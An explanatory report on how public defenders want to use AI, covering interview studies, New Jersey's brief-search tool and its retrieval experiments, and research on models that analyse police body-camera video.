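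Public defenders wanted modest help from AI in finding evidence, which they expected to judge themselves. They wanted transcripts, because they read faster than they can listen, and summaries, so they could decide whether a file was worth opening. They also wanted to find the minute in a recording when an officer reads a suspect his rights, and to identify which of a thousand documents are copies of each other.

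In legal research, too, defenders mostly wanted help finding things. A federal defender with more than 40 years' experience said that about 95% of the cases a traditional keyword search returns are useless, and that weeding them out is among the hardest tasks in criminal law research. Others wanted a survey of how every state treats an issue such as the insanity defence, or a quick introduction to a science relevant to one case. Defenders were less interested in help with drafting. They usually start a motion from a template or an old motion shared around the office, though a few had used ChatGPT to tighten their own prose.

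Some participants already used AI, or were willing to use it, to put legal language into plain words for clients. One suggested rewriting letters at the reading level of an 11-year-old, since many of his clients had little schooling. Others imagined flowcharts of the court process that a client could take away. But they would not let a model replace the conversation with the client. A lawyer can tell from a client's awkward pause that an explanation has gone badly, and the law professors worried that students who left such conversations to AI would never learn to notice these signs.

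Public defenders wanted AI least for courtroom work and strategy. AI might help a lawyer prepare a cross-examination or a closing statement, but she can't stop mid-argument to check its suggestions, so a tool for use during a hearing would have to be almost perfect. Some courts also forbid electronic devices. One defender saw arguing in court as the part of the job that makes someone a lawyer.

Strategy includes deciding whether to challenge a search or accept a plea offer. A few participants could imagine asking a model for the pros and cons, but many thought these choices depended on experience and on what the client wants. A former defender explained that people charged with misdemeanours in Washington, D.C., have almost no reason to plead guilty, because the immediate penalties are minor but a conviction stays on their record. One participant would not type strategy into ChatGPT because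 it is some of the most privileged information a lawyer has.

Two former defenders said AI might have helped them brainstorm strategy early in their careers, before they had experience to draw on. But early-career lawyers were also the group the professors most wanted to protect from relying on it too much.

### Why most of them were not using it

Ten of the 17 participants had not used AI professionally. In the first version of the study, it was ten of 14, so the three people who joined later had apparently all used it. The sample is so small that adding them lowered the share of non-users from 71% to 59%.

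Cost was one of four main barriers, and it affected private lawyers who take court appointments the most. One in Washington State could not afford Westlaw and relied on the free database that comes with bar membership. A defender in a public office said that new technology needed vetting and funding approval, which slowed everything down. Prosecutors have automatic summaries of body-camera footage, but defenders' budgets don't cover them.

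Office rules can also limit how public defenders use AI. Some offices permit only the AI tools inside established legal databases, while others have no formal rules and give their lawyers general warnings. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI. One participant called such orders unenforceable because nobody agrees whether "generative AI" includes spelling correction. Training didn't always help, since many courses covered the dangers of AI but little good practice. In *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) advise offices to put someone in charge of working out their needs and policies, which would also give them more bargaining power with vendors.

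Every participant worried about confidentiality. They would not give a client's identifying details to a system their office had not approved. Several wanted a "closed universe", a tool that keeps all its data inside the office. One lawyer thought the worry was selective, because colleagues who raise it also keep files on Dropbox and click "agree" without reading the terms.

Cheong and colleagues favour open models, which an office can run on its own computers. They argue that sorting and summarising documents doesn't need the most advanced AI, and that capable open models now run on ordinary laptops. An office would still need technical staff, and perhaps better hardware. At least one federal defender office has built a system entirely on its own premises, according to a National Association for Public Defense conference programme (NAPD, 2026). Even then, offices couldn't use such a system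 on sensitive evidence where their agreements with prosecutors bar all AI from it.

The last barrier was poor output. Eight of the first 14 participants found current tools unhelpful or unreliable. One asked about the standard for declaring a mistrial because of conduct after the trial, and got a decision that only mentioned an earlier mistrial. A former defender described asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and getting a plausible answer that cited a case that did not support it. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented case, because the case is real and someone has to read the decision to find the mistake.

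Defenders' corrections could improve the output, but they wouldn't give an office the money for a subscription or change its rules. Defenders have more influence over confidentiality through the specification, where they can rule out any design that sends client files to an outside company. The complaints about quality may also be more out of date than the others, because models have improved a great deal since the first interviews in March 2025, while county budgets and the duty of confidentiality have not changed much.

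### The cost of checking everything

All participants wanted a person to check what AI produces. One wanted regulation to require it, because lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept the output unchecked. The professors warned that students who prepare everything with AI may not learn to think on their feet, as lawyers must in court. A model trained on court opinions could also give students a false picture of how judges and prosecutors behave.

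Checking is much easier for some tasks than for others. Cheong and colleagues point out that verifying the citations in a motion might take two hours, whereas verifying that AI has picked out the right events in 200 hours of video is an entirely different burden. Suppose the tool flags 20 clips of three minutes each. A lawyer can watch them in an hour and discard the wrong ones, but to be sure the tool missed nothing, she would have to watch the other 199 hours. So for video review, the task defenders most wanted help with, the checking they all asked for would use up the time saved.

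Some participants said they would use AI for a first pass through recordings, then watch them themselves as the case went on. That is realistic for a lawyer with a serious felony case, but less so for one with hundreds of misdemeanours. The researchers suggest asking which errors are tolerable and how to control them, since tired lawyers miss things too. This is sensible, but an office can't apply it without knowing how often a tool misses something important, and no public benchmark lets it check a vendor's product.

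### Who took part, and who did not

The team wrote to individual lawyers and contacted more than ten defender offices and related non-profits. One federal office invited the researchers to its weekly meeting, and five participants, almost a third of the final sample, came from that visit. Princeton and the defender offices ruled out paying government employees because payment could count as lobbying, but other participants could receive $50. The recruitment page also offered a chance to learn about AI, credit in publications, and a continuing role in shaping the tool.

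These rules make it easiest to pay the people least involved in casework. Only nine of the 17 participants, counting the investigator, worked in defence offices at the time. The professors' jobs probably shaped the findings, since the concern about over-reliance came mostly from participants who teach. A project can also expect only about an hour of unpaid time from a busy defender. Longer design work, such as marking up evidence for a test set, would probably require an office to give its lawyers time away from their cases.

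Cheong and colleagues reply that they kept interviewing until new conversations produced no new themes (saturation), and that their participants came from a variety of jurisdictions. Both are fair reasons to think the list of wishes and worries is reasonably complete, but they give less support to the percentages. Saturation covers only the people who agreed to talk, and the lawyers who never answered may have had different ideas. Seventeen people, five of them recruited through one office, are also too few to show how opinion differs between states.

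The team interviewed no clients, but defenders spoke on their behalf. One said that "clients have a right to counsel, not to machines". But not every client has an attentive lawyer. Boudin told Marketplace that a private firm working for a flat fee in San Benito County, California, was spending less than five minutes with each client. A client of that firm might welcome a clear letter written by a model but object to a model transcribing his calls from jail.

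What defenders said in the interviews they would use can differ from what they do use. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Many were reluctant to change their routines or doubted the benefits, and some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. The Princeton participants wanted little help with strategy, and predicting a sentence is closer to strategy than to sorting evidence, so defenders might well use a good transcription tool. But a developer would have to count how often they opened it to find out.

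## A search tool built with the New Jersey public defender's office

Phil Murphy, then governor of New Jersey, announced Princeton University's partnership with the state public defender's office in a speech on 11 April 2024. The office announced the launch of the resulting tool, the OPD Resource Library, on 8 July 2026. In the 27 months between, the partners abandoned two designs, ran three rounds of testing with defenders and trained several models on the defenders' feedback. Stammbach and colleagues published the experiments, so readers can trace how the marks defenders made on screen were used to change a model's weights.

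### Two designs the partners gave up

The partners began with generated answers from NotebookLM, which finds relevant passages and then writes an answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. This is supposed to keep answers close to the sources, but 66% of the answers in the defenders' trial had problems. The trial had only 100 queries, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 75%. Even at 57%, a lawyer would have to check every answer.

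In its launch statement, the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) draws the broad conclusion from these tests that the products on the market suited neither the way public defenders write and argue nor their need for security. But generative tools have improved a great deal since the project began, and the office now uses some of them. The office's *FY 2026 Year in Review* (2026) reports that its lawyers summarise opinions and verify citations with AI tools inside commercial databases, and that it has bought licences for CoCounsel, the AI assistant sold with Westlaw. The NotebookLM result was a good reason to build something else at the time, but it is weak evidence of how a current tool would perform.

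The partners also rejected a search engine for case law, although some of the defenders' questions need one. One defender asked whether any published New Jersey opinion had addressed *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision about threats. To answer, a system would have to find and read every New Jersey opinion that cites the case, but the Library has no index of opinions.

They settled on a search engine for the office's own appeal briefs, which defenders already consulted and trusted. Lawyers used to piece arguments together from old files scattered across the office's 66 locations, a habit the annual review calls "Frankenbriefing". The search engine is a modest tool, but its mistakes do little harm. A lawyer who opens an irrelevant brief loses a minute or two, whereas an invented citation in a generated answer can end up in front of a judge.

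### How a search runs

The team divided its collection of 2,896 briefs into about 140,000 passages. The launched version also covers about 200 internal documents and 350 directives.

An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a lawyer types a query, the same model turns that into numbers too. The system then looks for the passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's:

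similarity(*q*, *p*) = *q* · *p* / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* and *p* are the embeddings of the query and the passage, *q* · *p* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |*q*| and |*p*| are their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 and one at (1, 0) has 0.6, so the search ranks the first passage higher.

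Embedding search is fast because the model can embed all 140,000 passages in advance. The drawback is that the numerical summary of each passage can't take the query into account. A reranker processes the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. It is too slow to run on the whole collection, so it only re-scores the best candidates from the embedding search.

The lawyer gets five results by default, each with the original PDF and the relevant section highlighted. The model's summary of each result stays hidden until the lawyer expands it. The lawyer then sees a large, bold warning that the summary may be incomplete, wrong or invented, and the page blocks copying. The instructions tell lawyers to use summaries only to decide whether a document is worth opening. The tool runs on open models inside the state's own infrastructure, which addresses the confidentiality concerns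 raised in the Princeton interviews.

### What the team did with 194 queries

Defenders tested the search in three rounds. They entered 194 queries, rated up to five of the passages returned for each query as relevant or irrelevant, and could add comments. They rated 563 passages as relevant, about two-thirds of the total.

The queries averaged nine words. Some were ordinary questions, but others were only a rule number, such as "803(c)(27)", New Jersey's rule on children's statements about sexual offences. Defenders are used to legal databases that match exact words, and they searched the same way here. Embedding search handles such queries badly, and 38% of the results for keyword-style queries were unhelpful, the highest rate for any type of query. The researchers used the written comments to work out what each defender had been looking for.

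The team used the marks as a test set for comparing search models and as training data for a reranker. It fine-tuned Qwen3-Reranker-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the marks for 80% of the queries and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The third use was to imitate how defenders write queries. An embedding model needs thousands of training examples, far more than defenders could write. So the team fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, to take a passage a defender had marked and produce the query that led to it. The model could then generate queries that a defender might have used to find passages nobody had searched for. Data generated by a model in this way is called synthetic.

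The reranker gives the clearest evidence that the marks were worth collecting. Stammbach and colleagues scored rerankers by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of passages called relevant that really are, with recall *R*, the share of relevant passages that the model catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A rule that marks every passage as relevant has a recall of 1. Its precision on the test queries was 0.671, so its F1 was 0.803. Five of the six ready-made rerankers scored lower than this rule. The Qwen model scored 0.829 before fine-tuning and 0.884 after.

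The comparison is a little unfair to the ready-made models because F1 doesn't count correct rejections of irrelevant passages. Rejecting those passages is the main purpose of a reranker here, and the rule never does it. Four of the six ready-made models beat the rule on plain accuracy. The fine-tuned model also had the highest accuracy, with 85.1% of its verdicts correct, compared with 74.5% before training and 67.1% for the rule. The test covered fewer than 200 passages, so the exact figures are rough, but an improvement of ten points is unlikely to be chance.

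### Recall@5

For the embedding models, the team used a measure called Recall@5:

Recall@5 = relevant passages among the first five results / all passages marked relevant for that query

Suppose defenders have marked four passages as relevant to a query, and a model ranks them 2nd, 5th, 9th and 30th. Two of the four are in the first five, so Recall@5 for that query is 50%. A model's score is its average Recall@5 over all queries. The measure suits a tool that shows five results, since a lawyer with a hearing that afternoon probably won't look past them.

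The team measured Recall@5 on the office's own set, with the 194 queries, and on the public counterpart, which has 170 queries and passages from briefs and directives dated 2023 to 2025. Each query in the public set has 3.2 relevant passages on average, so a score of 36% means that a lawyer sees about one of these passages on the first page. The score understates how useful the page is, because a good passage that nobody has marked as relevant counts as a miss.

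### Why a search for "reverse 404(b)" fails

Evidence Rule 404(b) restricts the use of a person's other crimes to suggest that he committed the one at issue. It usually comes up when a prosecutor wants to tell the jury about a defendant's past. In "reverse 404(b)", the defence wants to show that someone else committed similar crimes and so may have committed this one. New Jersey courts are more lenient about such evidence because it doesn't prejudice the jury against the defendant. A defender who searches for "reverse 404(b)" therefore needs passages about the lenient test, not the stricter one that the prosecutor would argue for.

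This was one of the searches that went wrong. It is difficult because passages about the two kinds of evidence share almost all their vocabulary (other crimes, similarity, prejudice, the rule number), so their embeddings are close together, and because ordinary 404(b) disputes are much more common. For example, the collection might have three passages on reverse 404(b), with similarities to the query of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.81, and 40 on the ordinary rule, six of which score between 0.83 and 0.88. If four of those six score above 0.85, the lawyer sees one useful passage in the top five results, in fifth place, and Recall@5 is one in three. If five of them score above 0.85, she sees no useful passages in the top five.

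Keyword matching would not solve the problem either. "Reverse" is one of the most common words in appeal briefs, because nearly all of them ask a court to reverse something. Searching for the exact phrase would work better but would miss briefs that make the same argument using the term "third-party guilt."

The team tried using query expansion to add legal reasoning to the query before searching. A language model first writes out the legal issue, the governing rule, how the rule applies and a conclusion, the scheme American law students learn for analysing a case. It then turns this into a longer query. For "reverse 404(b)", the longer version might mention a defendant offering evidence of another person's similar crimes, which would bring the search closer to the right passages. The model's instructions forbid guessing statute numbers or introducing new facts. The model can still misinterpret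 a short query and steer the search toward the wrong passages.

### Training on the wrong kind of law

The team fine-tuned four small embedding models on pairs of queries and matching passages. In each step, the model receives 128 pairs and has to match every query to its own passage instead of the other 127. The loss for one query is

loss = −log [e^(*k* s(*q*, *p*)) / Σⱼ e^(*k* s(*q*, *p*ⱼ))]

where s is the similarity defined above, *p* is the right passage, the sum runs over all 128 passages, and *k* is a constant that sets how sharply the model must separate them. A model that cannot tell the passages apart has a loss of log 128, or 4.85. A model that always gives the right passage a far higher similarity than the rest has a loss near zero.

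Most of the other 127 passages will be about something else, so a model can do well at this without learning to separate reverse from ordinary 404(b). The roughly 280 passages that defenders rejected are the near misses it would need to learn that distinction. The team used them to train the reranker, which scores only the candidates that the embedding model has found.

Stammbach and colleagues compared five sources of training pairs. BarExam QA contains questions from the exam lawyers take to qualify, and LePaRD matches passages from court opinions with the precedents they quote. For the "naive" synthetic data, an ordinary Llama model wrote a query for each passage after seeing four real examples. The "curated" data came from the version of Llama trained on the defenders' marks. The fine-tuned reranker then removed weak pairs, and another model removed passages that contained only facts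 or a table of contents, which defenders had rarely found relevant. The fifth source was the curated data with expanded queries.

| Training data | Office's own set, average of four models | Public set, average of four models | Public set, E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarExam QA | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| LePaRD | −10.5 | −9.0 | −8.0 |
| Naive synthetic | −4.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Curated synthetic | +1.0 | +2.7 | +3.7 |
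| Curated, with query expansion | +4.1 | +6.2 | +8.9 |

The figures are changes in Recall@5, in percentage points, from the same model before fine-tuning.

Training on LePaRD made all four models worse at finding what defenders wanted, even though it made them much better at LePaRD. Training on naive synthetic data hurt three of the four. Training on BarExam QA slightly improved three models, and the average change was negative only because the fourth, a small Qwen model, lost about eight points on the office's set and four on the public one.

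Curation seems to have helped by making the queries more like a lawyer's searches. One naive query asks how "age-related developmental differences" affect the evaluation of children, which sounds like an essay question. A curated one reads "waiver of rights by defendant with limited English proficiency", which is how a lawyer in a hurry might put it. BarExam QA's queries are even less like a lawyer's searches, with whole paragraphs about fictional plaintiffs.

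The best result came from E5-large-v2, a Microsoft model with fewer than a billion parameters. Its Recall@5 on the public set rose from 27.4% to 36.3%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with eight billion parameters, scored 37.1% without fine-tuning. A state agency that runs its own servers would save money by using the smaller model, although expanding each query with a large language model would offset some of the saving.

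Only part of this improvement came from the defenders. The curated data added 3.7 of the 8.9 points, and the other 5.2 came from adding query expansion, which relies on a textbook method and a general model. On the office's own set, the curated data raised E5-large-v2 by only 0.2 points, and expansion raised it by another 3.9. In these training runs, the team added expansion only to the curated data, so it is unclear how well it would have worked with naive queries. Without training, expansion helped the smaller models and hurt the larger ones.

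Stammbach and colleagues conclude that mismatched subject matter and a lack of realistic data may limit legal search more than model size does. The harm from LePaRD supports the point about subject matter. But the highest score on each set came from a large model with no training on public defence. On the office's own set, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 40.2%, compared with 33.7% for the improved E5-large-v2. The figures better support a narrower conclusion, that an office that can't run a large model can make up some of the difference with its lawyers' judgements. An office that can run one might do best to use those judgements in a reranker, where they helped even a model with eight billion parameters.

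### Marks only on what the system showed

Defenders could judge only the passages that the search returned. They judged about 840, or 0.6% of the collection. The team treats the other 139,000 as irrelevant when it tests a model.

The first version of the tool returned the top five passages found by NV-Embed-v2, a model from NVIDIA. NV-Embed has perfect recall on queries from that version because every passage marked relevant was one it had found. Suppose it returns five passages for a query and the defender marks two as relevant, but the collection contains eight better ones that she never sees. A new model that returns five of those eight would help her more but score zero, because none of them had been marked relevant.

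The effect is large enough to change which model scores higher. NV-Embed scored 51.9% on the office's set, almost 12 points ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but 31.3% on the public set, almost six points behind. An office that chose its search model by testing on its own feedback would have kept the one it already had and thought the evidence strongly supported that choice.

Stammbach and colleagues acknowledge that the office's set inflates NV-Embed's score. The bias extends to training, since the reranker and the query generator both learned from the same marks. If NV-Embed never finds a certain kind of passage, no defender can mark it, and the reranker gets no examples of it. The generator learns only from queries that produced at least one relevant result, so it learns nothing from the searches that failed completely, which most need fixing.

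Any tool that collects feedback on its own output has this problem, and more feedback of the same kind does not fix it. Search researchers usually address it by running several different systems, including a keyword search, on each query and mixing the results before anyone judges them. Defenders could also add a relevant brief they know of that the tool missed. Both methods take more of the lawyers' time, but an office could use them for only a few dozen queries.

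### How much the public set can settle

The public set avoids NV-Embed's built-in advantage, but its labels are uncertain. When an independent annotator judged passages from it, agreement with the original labels was only fair, with a kappa of 0.36. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call 60% of passages relevant, they will agree on 52% by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). A kappa of 0.36 would then mean they agreed on about 69%. People often disagree about relevance because it depends on what the lawyer needed, which is hard to tell from a query of two or three words.

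Noisy labels usually lower every model's score without favouring one, so large differences, such as the nine points lost by training on LePaRD, are probably real, though small ones may not be. The published margin of error for the improved E5-large-v2 is about half a point either way, but it covers only the variation between five training runs. The choice of queries adds more uncertainty. If recall on individual queries has a standard deviation of 35 points, a score averaged over 170 of them has a standard error of 2.7 points. The 0.8-point difference between E5-large-v2 and the large Qwen model is therefore too small to show which is better.

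The two sets rank the untrained models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be an identical order. The team takes this as a sign that outsiders can use the public set in place of the private one. That seems fair, but the sets are not independent, since both use queries that New Jersey defenders submitted. The people who labelled the public set could often see which passages defenders had marked for the same query, and the team chose what to label partly with the reranker trained on those marks. Anything the office's feedback missed could easily be missing from the public set too.

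The gains from curated data raise a similar problem. The query generator learned from the defenders' queries, and the tests used queries from the same defenders. The team kept the marked passages out of the naive synthetic data to avoid training on the answers, but a generator exposed to the test queries may produce synthetic queries unusually close to them. Testing on queries from defenders who took no part in the first three rounds would show how much of the improvement carries over to new users.

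A relevant passage can also rely on outdated law. Of the 563 passages defenders marked as relevant, 357 came from briefs written between 1998 and 2019, and only 66 from 2023 or later. One query is whether *State v. Pena-Flores* is still good law. In 2015, New Jersey's supreme court abandoned that case's test for searching cars without a warrant, but older briefs rely on it. Under the guidelines for labelling the public set, which use this case as an example, annotators should accept a passage if it names the case and suits the topic. A model that returned an argument based on the old test would therefore get full marks. The lawyer has to notice the date, or check the case in a legal database that tracks later decisions.

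### Whether defenders use it

All the office's lawyers and staff can use the Library. The office's launch statement and annual review do not include figures on how many of them use it, how often, or how much time it saves. Neither do the researchers' articles or outside coverage of the launch, such as ABA Journal's *New Jersey introduces 'first-of-its-kind' AI tool for public defenders*.

Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the office, has made the boldest claim about the tool. Stammbach and Henderson quote her telling an OECD meeting in 2025, before the public launch, that work that "once took hours" for the office's lawyers "now takes seconds". She was comparing the time lawyers spent gathering the main arguments for a brief with the time the tool takes to return results. A lawyer still has to read the passages, choose between them and check that the law is current. If gathering arguments used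 to take two hours and reading and checking the results takes 40 minutes, the tool saves an hour and 20 minutes. That would be very useful, but nobody has published a measurement of the time saved.

In July 2026, ABA Journal quoted Sellitti as saying that if she could "automate the mundane", her lawyers could spend more time with clients. By August, Stammbach and Henderson were also stating this hope as fact, writing that defenders "now have more time" for clients, again without figures.

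Effects on cases would be much harder to detect. In the 2026 financial year the office's appellate section filed 381 briefs in the state's intermediate appeal court and won 91 appeals there. Comparing those numbers with next year's would not isolate the Library's effect, because the office also introduced CoCounsel, trained its lawyers to file more appeals before trial and is about to hire more than 40 new defenders. The office could have learned more by giving a randomly chosen group of its 66 locations the tool a few months before the others and comparing how long lawyers in each group took to write a brief. Now that everyone has access, the office can still count searches and see which results lawyers open, or ask a sample of lawyers to time their research with and without the tool.

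Such a test should include a simpler alternative. The unit that handles the state's drug courts has put its sample briefs, case law and advice in a shared online folder with no AI. That may work nearly as well as a trained search model for a small collection that one team knows well. The Library's advantage should be greatest when a lawyer needs an argument from an office she has never dealt with and doesn't know what its author called it.

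## Body-camera video: the need and the missing feedback loop

The New Jersey tool searches briefs that defenders wrote. But the defenders Cheong and colleagues interviewed wanted help most with evidence from the other side, much of which is police body-camera video.

Warren and Salehi (2022), in *Trial by File Formats*, interviewed 21 people who work in or around public defence. Where police wore cameras, even a drink-driving or petty theft case brought several hours of video, and a felony case could bring 150 or 200 hours. Most felony defenders could not watch everything, though they disagreed about whether their clients suffered for it. Recordings often arrived as a pile of files whose names gave neither the time nor the officer. Watching them also kept clients waiting, and one lawyer described telling people in jail who wanted to go home that he hadn't got to their video yet.

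Defenders still try to watch the footage, because it can contradict the police report or reveal a witness nobody has interviewed. Kimpel argues in *Violent Videos* that reviewing so much digital evidence also adds to burnout and secondary trauma among defence lawyers.

### What a useful tool has to do

Most of Warren and Salehi's participants wanted software that would transcribe, label and sort footage. Transcription alone can help a lot. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California received about 6,500 videos of traffic stops while suing Siskiyou County, whose deputies it accused of targeting Asian Americans. *How Processing Body-Worn Camera Footage Led to Reform on Traffic Stops*, by the human rights research group HRDAG, describes how one of the group's data scientists transcribed the recordings and helped the lawyers find particular stops. A partial settlement that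 December restricted vehicle stops. The lawyers also had statistics showing that 28% of the drivers stopped in 2021 were Asian American, in a county where about 2% of adults are, so it is hard to tell how much the video search contributed.

A transcript leaves out anything nobody mentions, such as a hand moving to a holster. It can also mislead. Some police forces use software that drafts reports from the audio, and HRDAG notes that officers who know this sometimes narrate events for the camera. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the transcript suggests a struggle that only the video can disprove.

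A useful tool would therefore take a question such as "when does the officer first reach into the car?" and return the time and a clip the lawyer can play. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a police system that works roughly this way. A model processes the video and audio in 30-second windows and stores a description of each. When an officer asks a question, the system searches the descriptions, then runs the model again on the matching windows before citing them. This second pass can catch a false match, but it can't recover an event that the first description left out. Defenders would have trouble getting the system because the team offers its code only to law-enforcement and public-safety agencies.

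Whether the officer's reach into the car was a search, and whether the driver agreed to it, are questions for the lawyer.

### How well models read police video

In *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing models recognise events in police body-camera footage. They collected 185 hours of public recordings from police departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting, for example, whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help (Princeton Engineering, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*).

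The team tested 12 vision-language models, which take images or video and text and answer in text. They included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaMA-VID, a research model. The best models identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst did so 11% of the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to recognise a drawn weapon, so the overall figure probably overstates how well the models detect the events a defender most needs to find. The researchers attribute the models' errors to training video that is staged, steady and well lit. They did not test the specialised products that companies sell to police.

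Chung told Princeton Engineering that 77% would be a decent score for identifying dog breeds, but that even 95% would not be good enough to use a system on police footage. His co-author Gonzalez Saez-Diez argued that the reason is trust, because people will always question whether a system helps if it fails one time in 20.

Whether a model is accurate enough for a defender depends on the job. Suppose a felony case has 200 hours of video, or 12,000 one-minute clips, and an officer has a gun drawn in ten of them. A model that correctly labels 95% of the clips with a drawn gun and 95% of those without one would flag nine or ten of the ten, and about 600 others by mistake. The lawyer could watch every flagged clip in about ten hours instead of 200. But if the model's mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that it missed at least one of the ten, so she could not rely on it when telling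 a court that something never happened.

Google, OpenAI and Alibaba have all released newer models since. In *From Weapons to Events* (November 2026), Mustafa and Husain tested several of them on 27 recordings from British police forces, 118 minutes in all. They compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with their own system, which combines several models, including GPT-5. Each system had to list events from 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times, and transcribe who said what.

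The team's own system did best on five of six measures. Its F1 for finding events was 63.1 out of 100. If precision and recall were equal, it would have missed about 37 of every 100 events. Nothing in the recording supported 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker. Such misattributions could do real damage in a criminal case, where it matters whether the driver or the officer said "it's his".

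These scores aren't comparable with the 77% in *EgoPolice*, because finding an event and timing it is harder than describing a short clip. The test also used only 27 recordings. News outlets had published 24 of them, so the models may have seen some in training. Two other models proposed labels and people corrected them, but the correctors may have overlooked events that those two models missed. The results still suggest that newer general models had not solved the problem. The study didn't involve training a model on body-camera footage, so it doesn't show how much that would help.

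### Tools built for defenders

JusticeText is the best-known product for defence lawyers. Two University of Chicago students founded the company, and they developed the earliest prototypes with lawyers in Chicago, according to Sonday's *JusticeText* (2025). The software transcribes recordings, summarises them and flags events such as a sobriety test or the reading of a suspect's rights. Lawyers can search the text and match it with the video, according to Axios' *Putting AI to work for public defenders* (2024). More than 70 public defence agencies now use the product, and the company collects their views in listening sessions. Defenders' feedback therefore informs the specification and the interface, but Sonday does not mention training any model on their corrections.

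The only published evidence of benefit is company claims. JusticeText says users free up nearly half their time. It also says an investigator in Nevada reviewed almost 19 hours of body-camera video in two hours, saving about 17. That figure is the full length of the recordings minus the two hours of work, so it includes every unwatched hour as time saved. It would be the same if the software had missed the most important moment in the case. The company also says the product helped reduce a murder charge to manslaughter in Florida, where a defender used it to find footage that the prosecution had not introduced. A lawyer with enough time might have found the same footage.

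A project at New York University is at an earlier stage. NYU Steinhardt's *ADAPPT Lab awarded Heising-Simons Foundation grant* announces $450,000 for open-source software that will list and summarise digital evidence, with links to the originals. The software will also flag contradictions between sources, which lawyers will verify, and check a lawyer's planned claims against the record. The lawyers' verdicts would be valuable test data, but the announcement describes no plan to collect them and no role for defenders in the design. It mentions a planned evaluation but reports no results.

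In *Human-Machine Teaming for Effective Data Work at Scale*, Chasins, Hellerstein and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, plan tools that defenders can use without programming. One would extract frames of body-camera video that may show misconduct. Salehi, who co-wrote the interview study, helps lead the project, so what defenders told her has probably influenced its specification. The project summary lists aims but no measurements. DocETL, a separate tool from the lab of another project leader, Aditya Parameswaran, is already available. Paper Prisons' *Using New Generative AI Data-Processing Tool, DocETL* (2025) recommends it for finding racially biased language in California cases, but it works on documents rather than video.

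Police have had more say in research on the video images. Mustafa and Husain chose their tasks after meeting with two staff members of a British police service. In New York State, the Rochester Police Department helped design OpenBWC, a system for reviewing the department's footage. *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) added labels to OpenBWC for the setting of each ten-second window and for the amount of movement, including foot pursuits. Those labels suit a police trainer, but a defender would probably rather have one that marks when an officer asks permission to search.

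### Whose reading of the clip

An office that wanted to train a model on people's judgements would first have to choose the people. In *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability*, Graham, Alcocer and colleagues (2026) set out to analyse traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. They hired people of varied backgrounds to label recordings of the stops, and made a special effort to recruit both former police officers and people who had been arrested or imprisoned. They trained people with similar backgrounds together, so that nobody would talk anyone else out of an honest opinion.

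Two or three people watched and rated each video. They differed little on whether officers had searched anyone or found anything illegal, but they differed substantially on how respectful the officer was and how much danger the driver seemed to feel. For some questions, differences between raters explained at least as much of the variation in scores as differences between the videos.

This analysis compares individuals, so it does not show that former officers as a group rate stops differently from people with arrest records. The project's interviews give a better idea of why groups might differ: Black and Latino residents often feared that a stop would turn violent, whereas white residents worried more about the fine. *The ruling from the field stands*, a study of how police officers interpret body-camera footage, found that training and experience gave them a "police lens", but that they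 still read parts of the same events differently from one another.

*AI for Research* describes how a Stanford team used labels from legal experts to train models on New York police footage. Retired judges and members of the police department's independent monitoring team classified encounters, and the researchers trained models to do the same from transcripts. One model ranked recordings by how likely they were to contain a stop that officers had not documented as one. Of the 300 recordings it ranked highest, 36.3% contained such a stop, compared with 18.7% in the monitor's random samples. By reviewing only those 300, reviewers would find half of the undocumented stops that the monitor's team eventually identified, with a quarter of the effort.

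This is good evidence that experts' labels can train a useful tool for police recordings, although the model learned only from words. It also missed half the undocumented stops at that level of effort. That miss rate is acceptable to a monitor who wants to know how common a problem is, but not to a lawyer whose client was in one of the missed recordings.

Who should label footage for a defender's tool depends on the question. Any careful person can mark when the handcuffs went on, as the students did for *EgoPolice*. Retired judges can better say whether a court would call an encounter a stop. A lawyer preparing for a jury may want to know how people from different backgrounds would see a clip, so developers should keep those people's ratings separate instead of averaging them. Defenders know best which moments matter to a defence. They should mark the damaging ones too, because a model that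 learned to return only helpful footage would leave the lawyer unprepared for the prosecution's clips.

Collecting several points of view is expensive. Graham and colleagues spent about $600,000 on wages to label 1,000 stops, and they think capturing the full range of opinion would take hundreds of annotators. They also depended on the police for the recordings, and they warn that an agency that controls access may be able to veto the research.

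### A hypothetical training round

No published system appears to train a video model by reinforcement learning on defenders' feedback. The round described here is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative.

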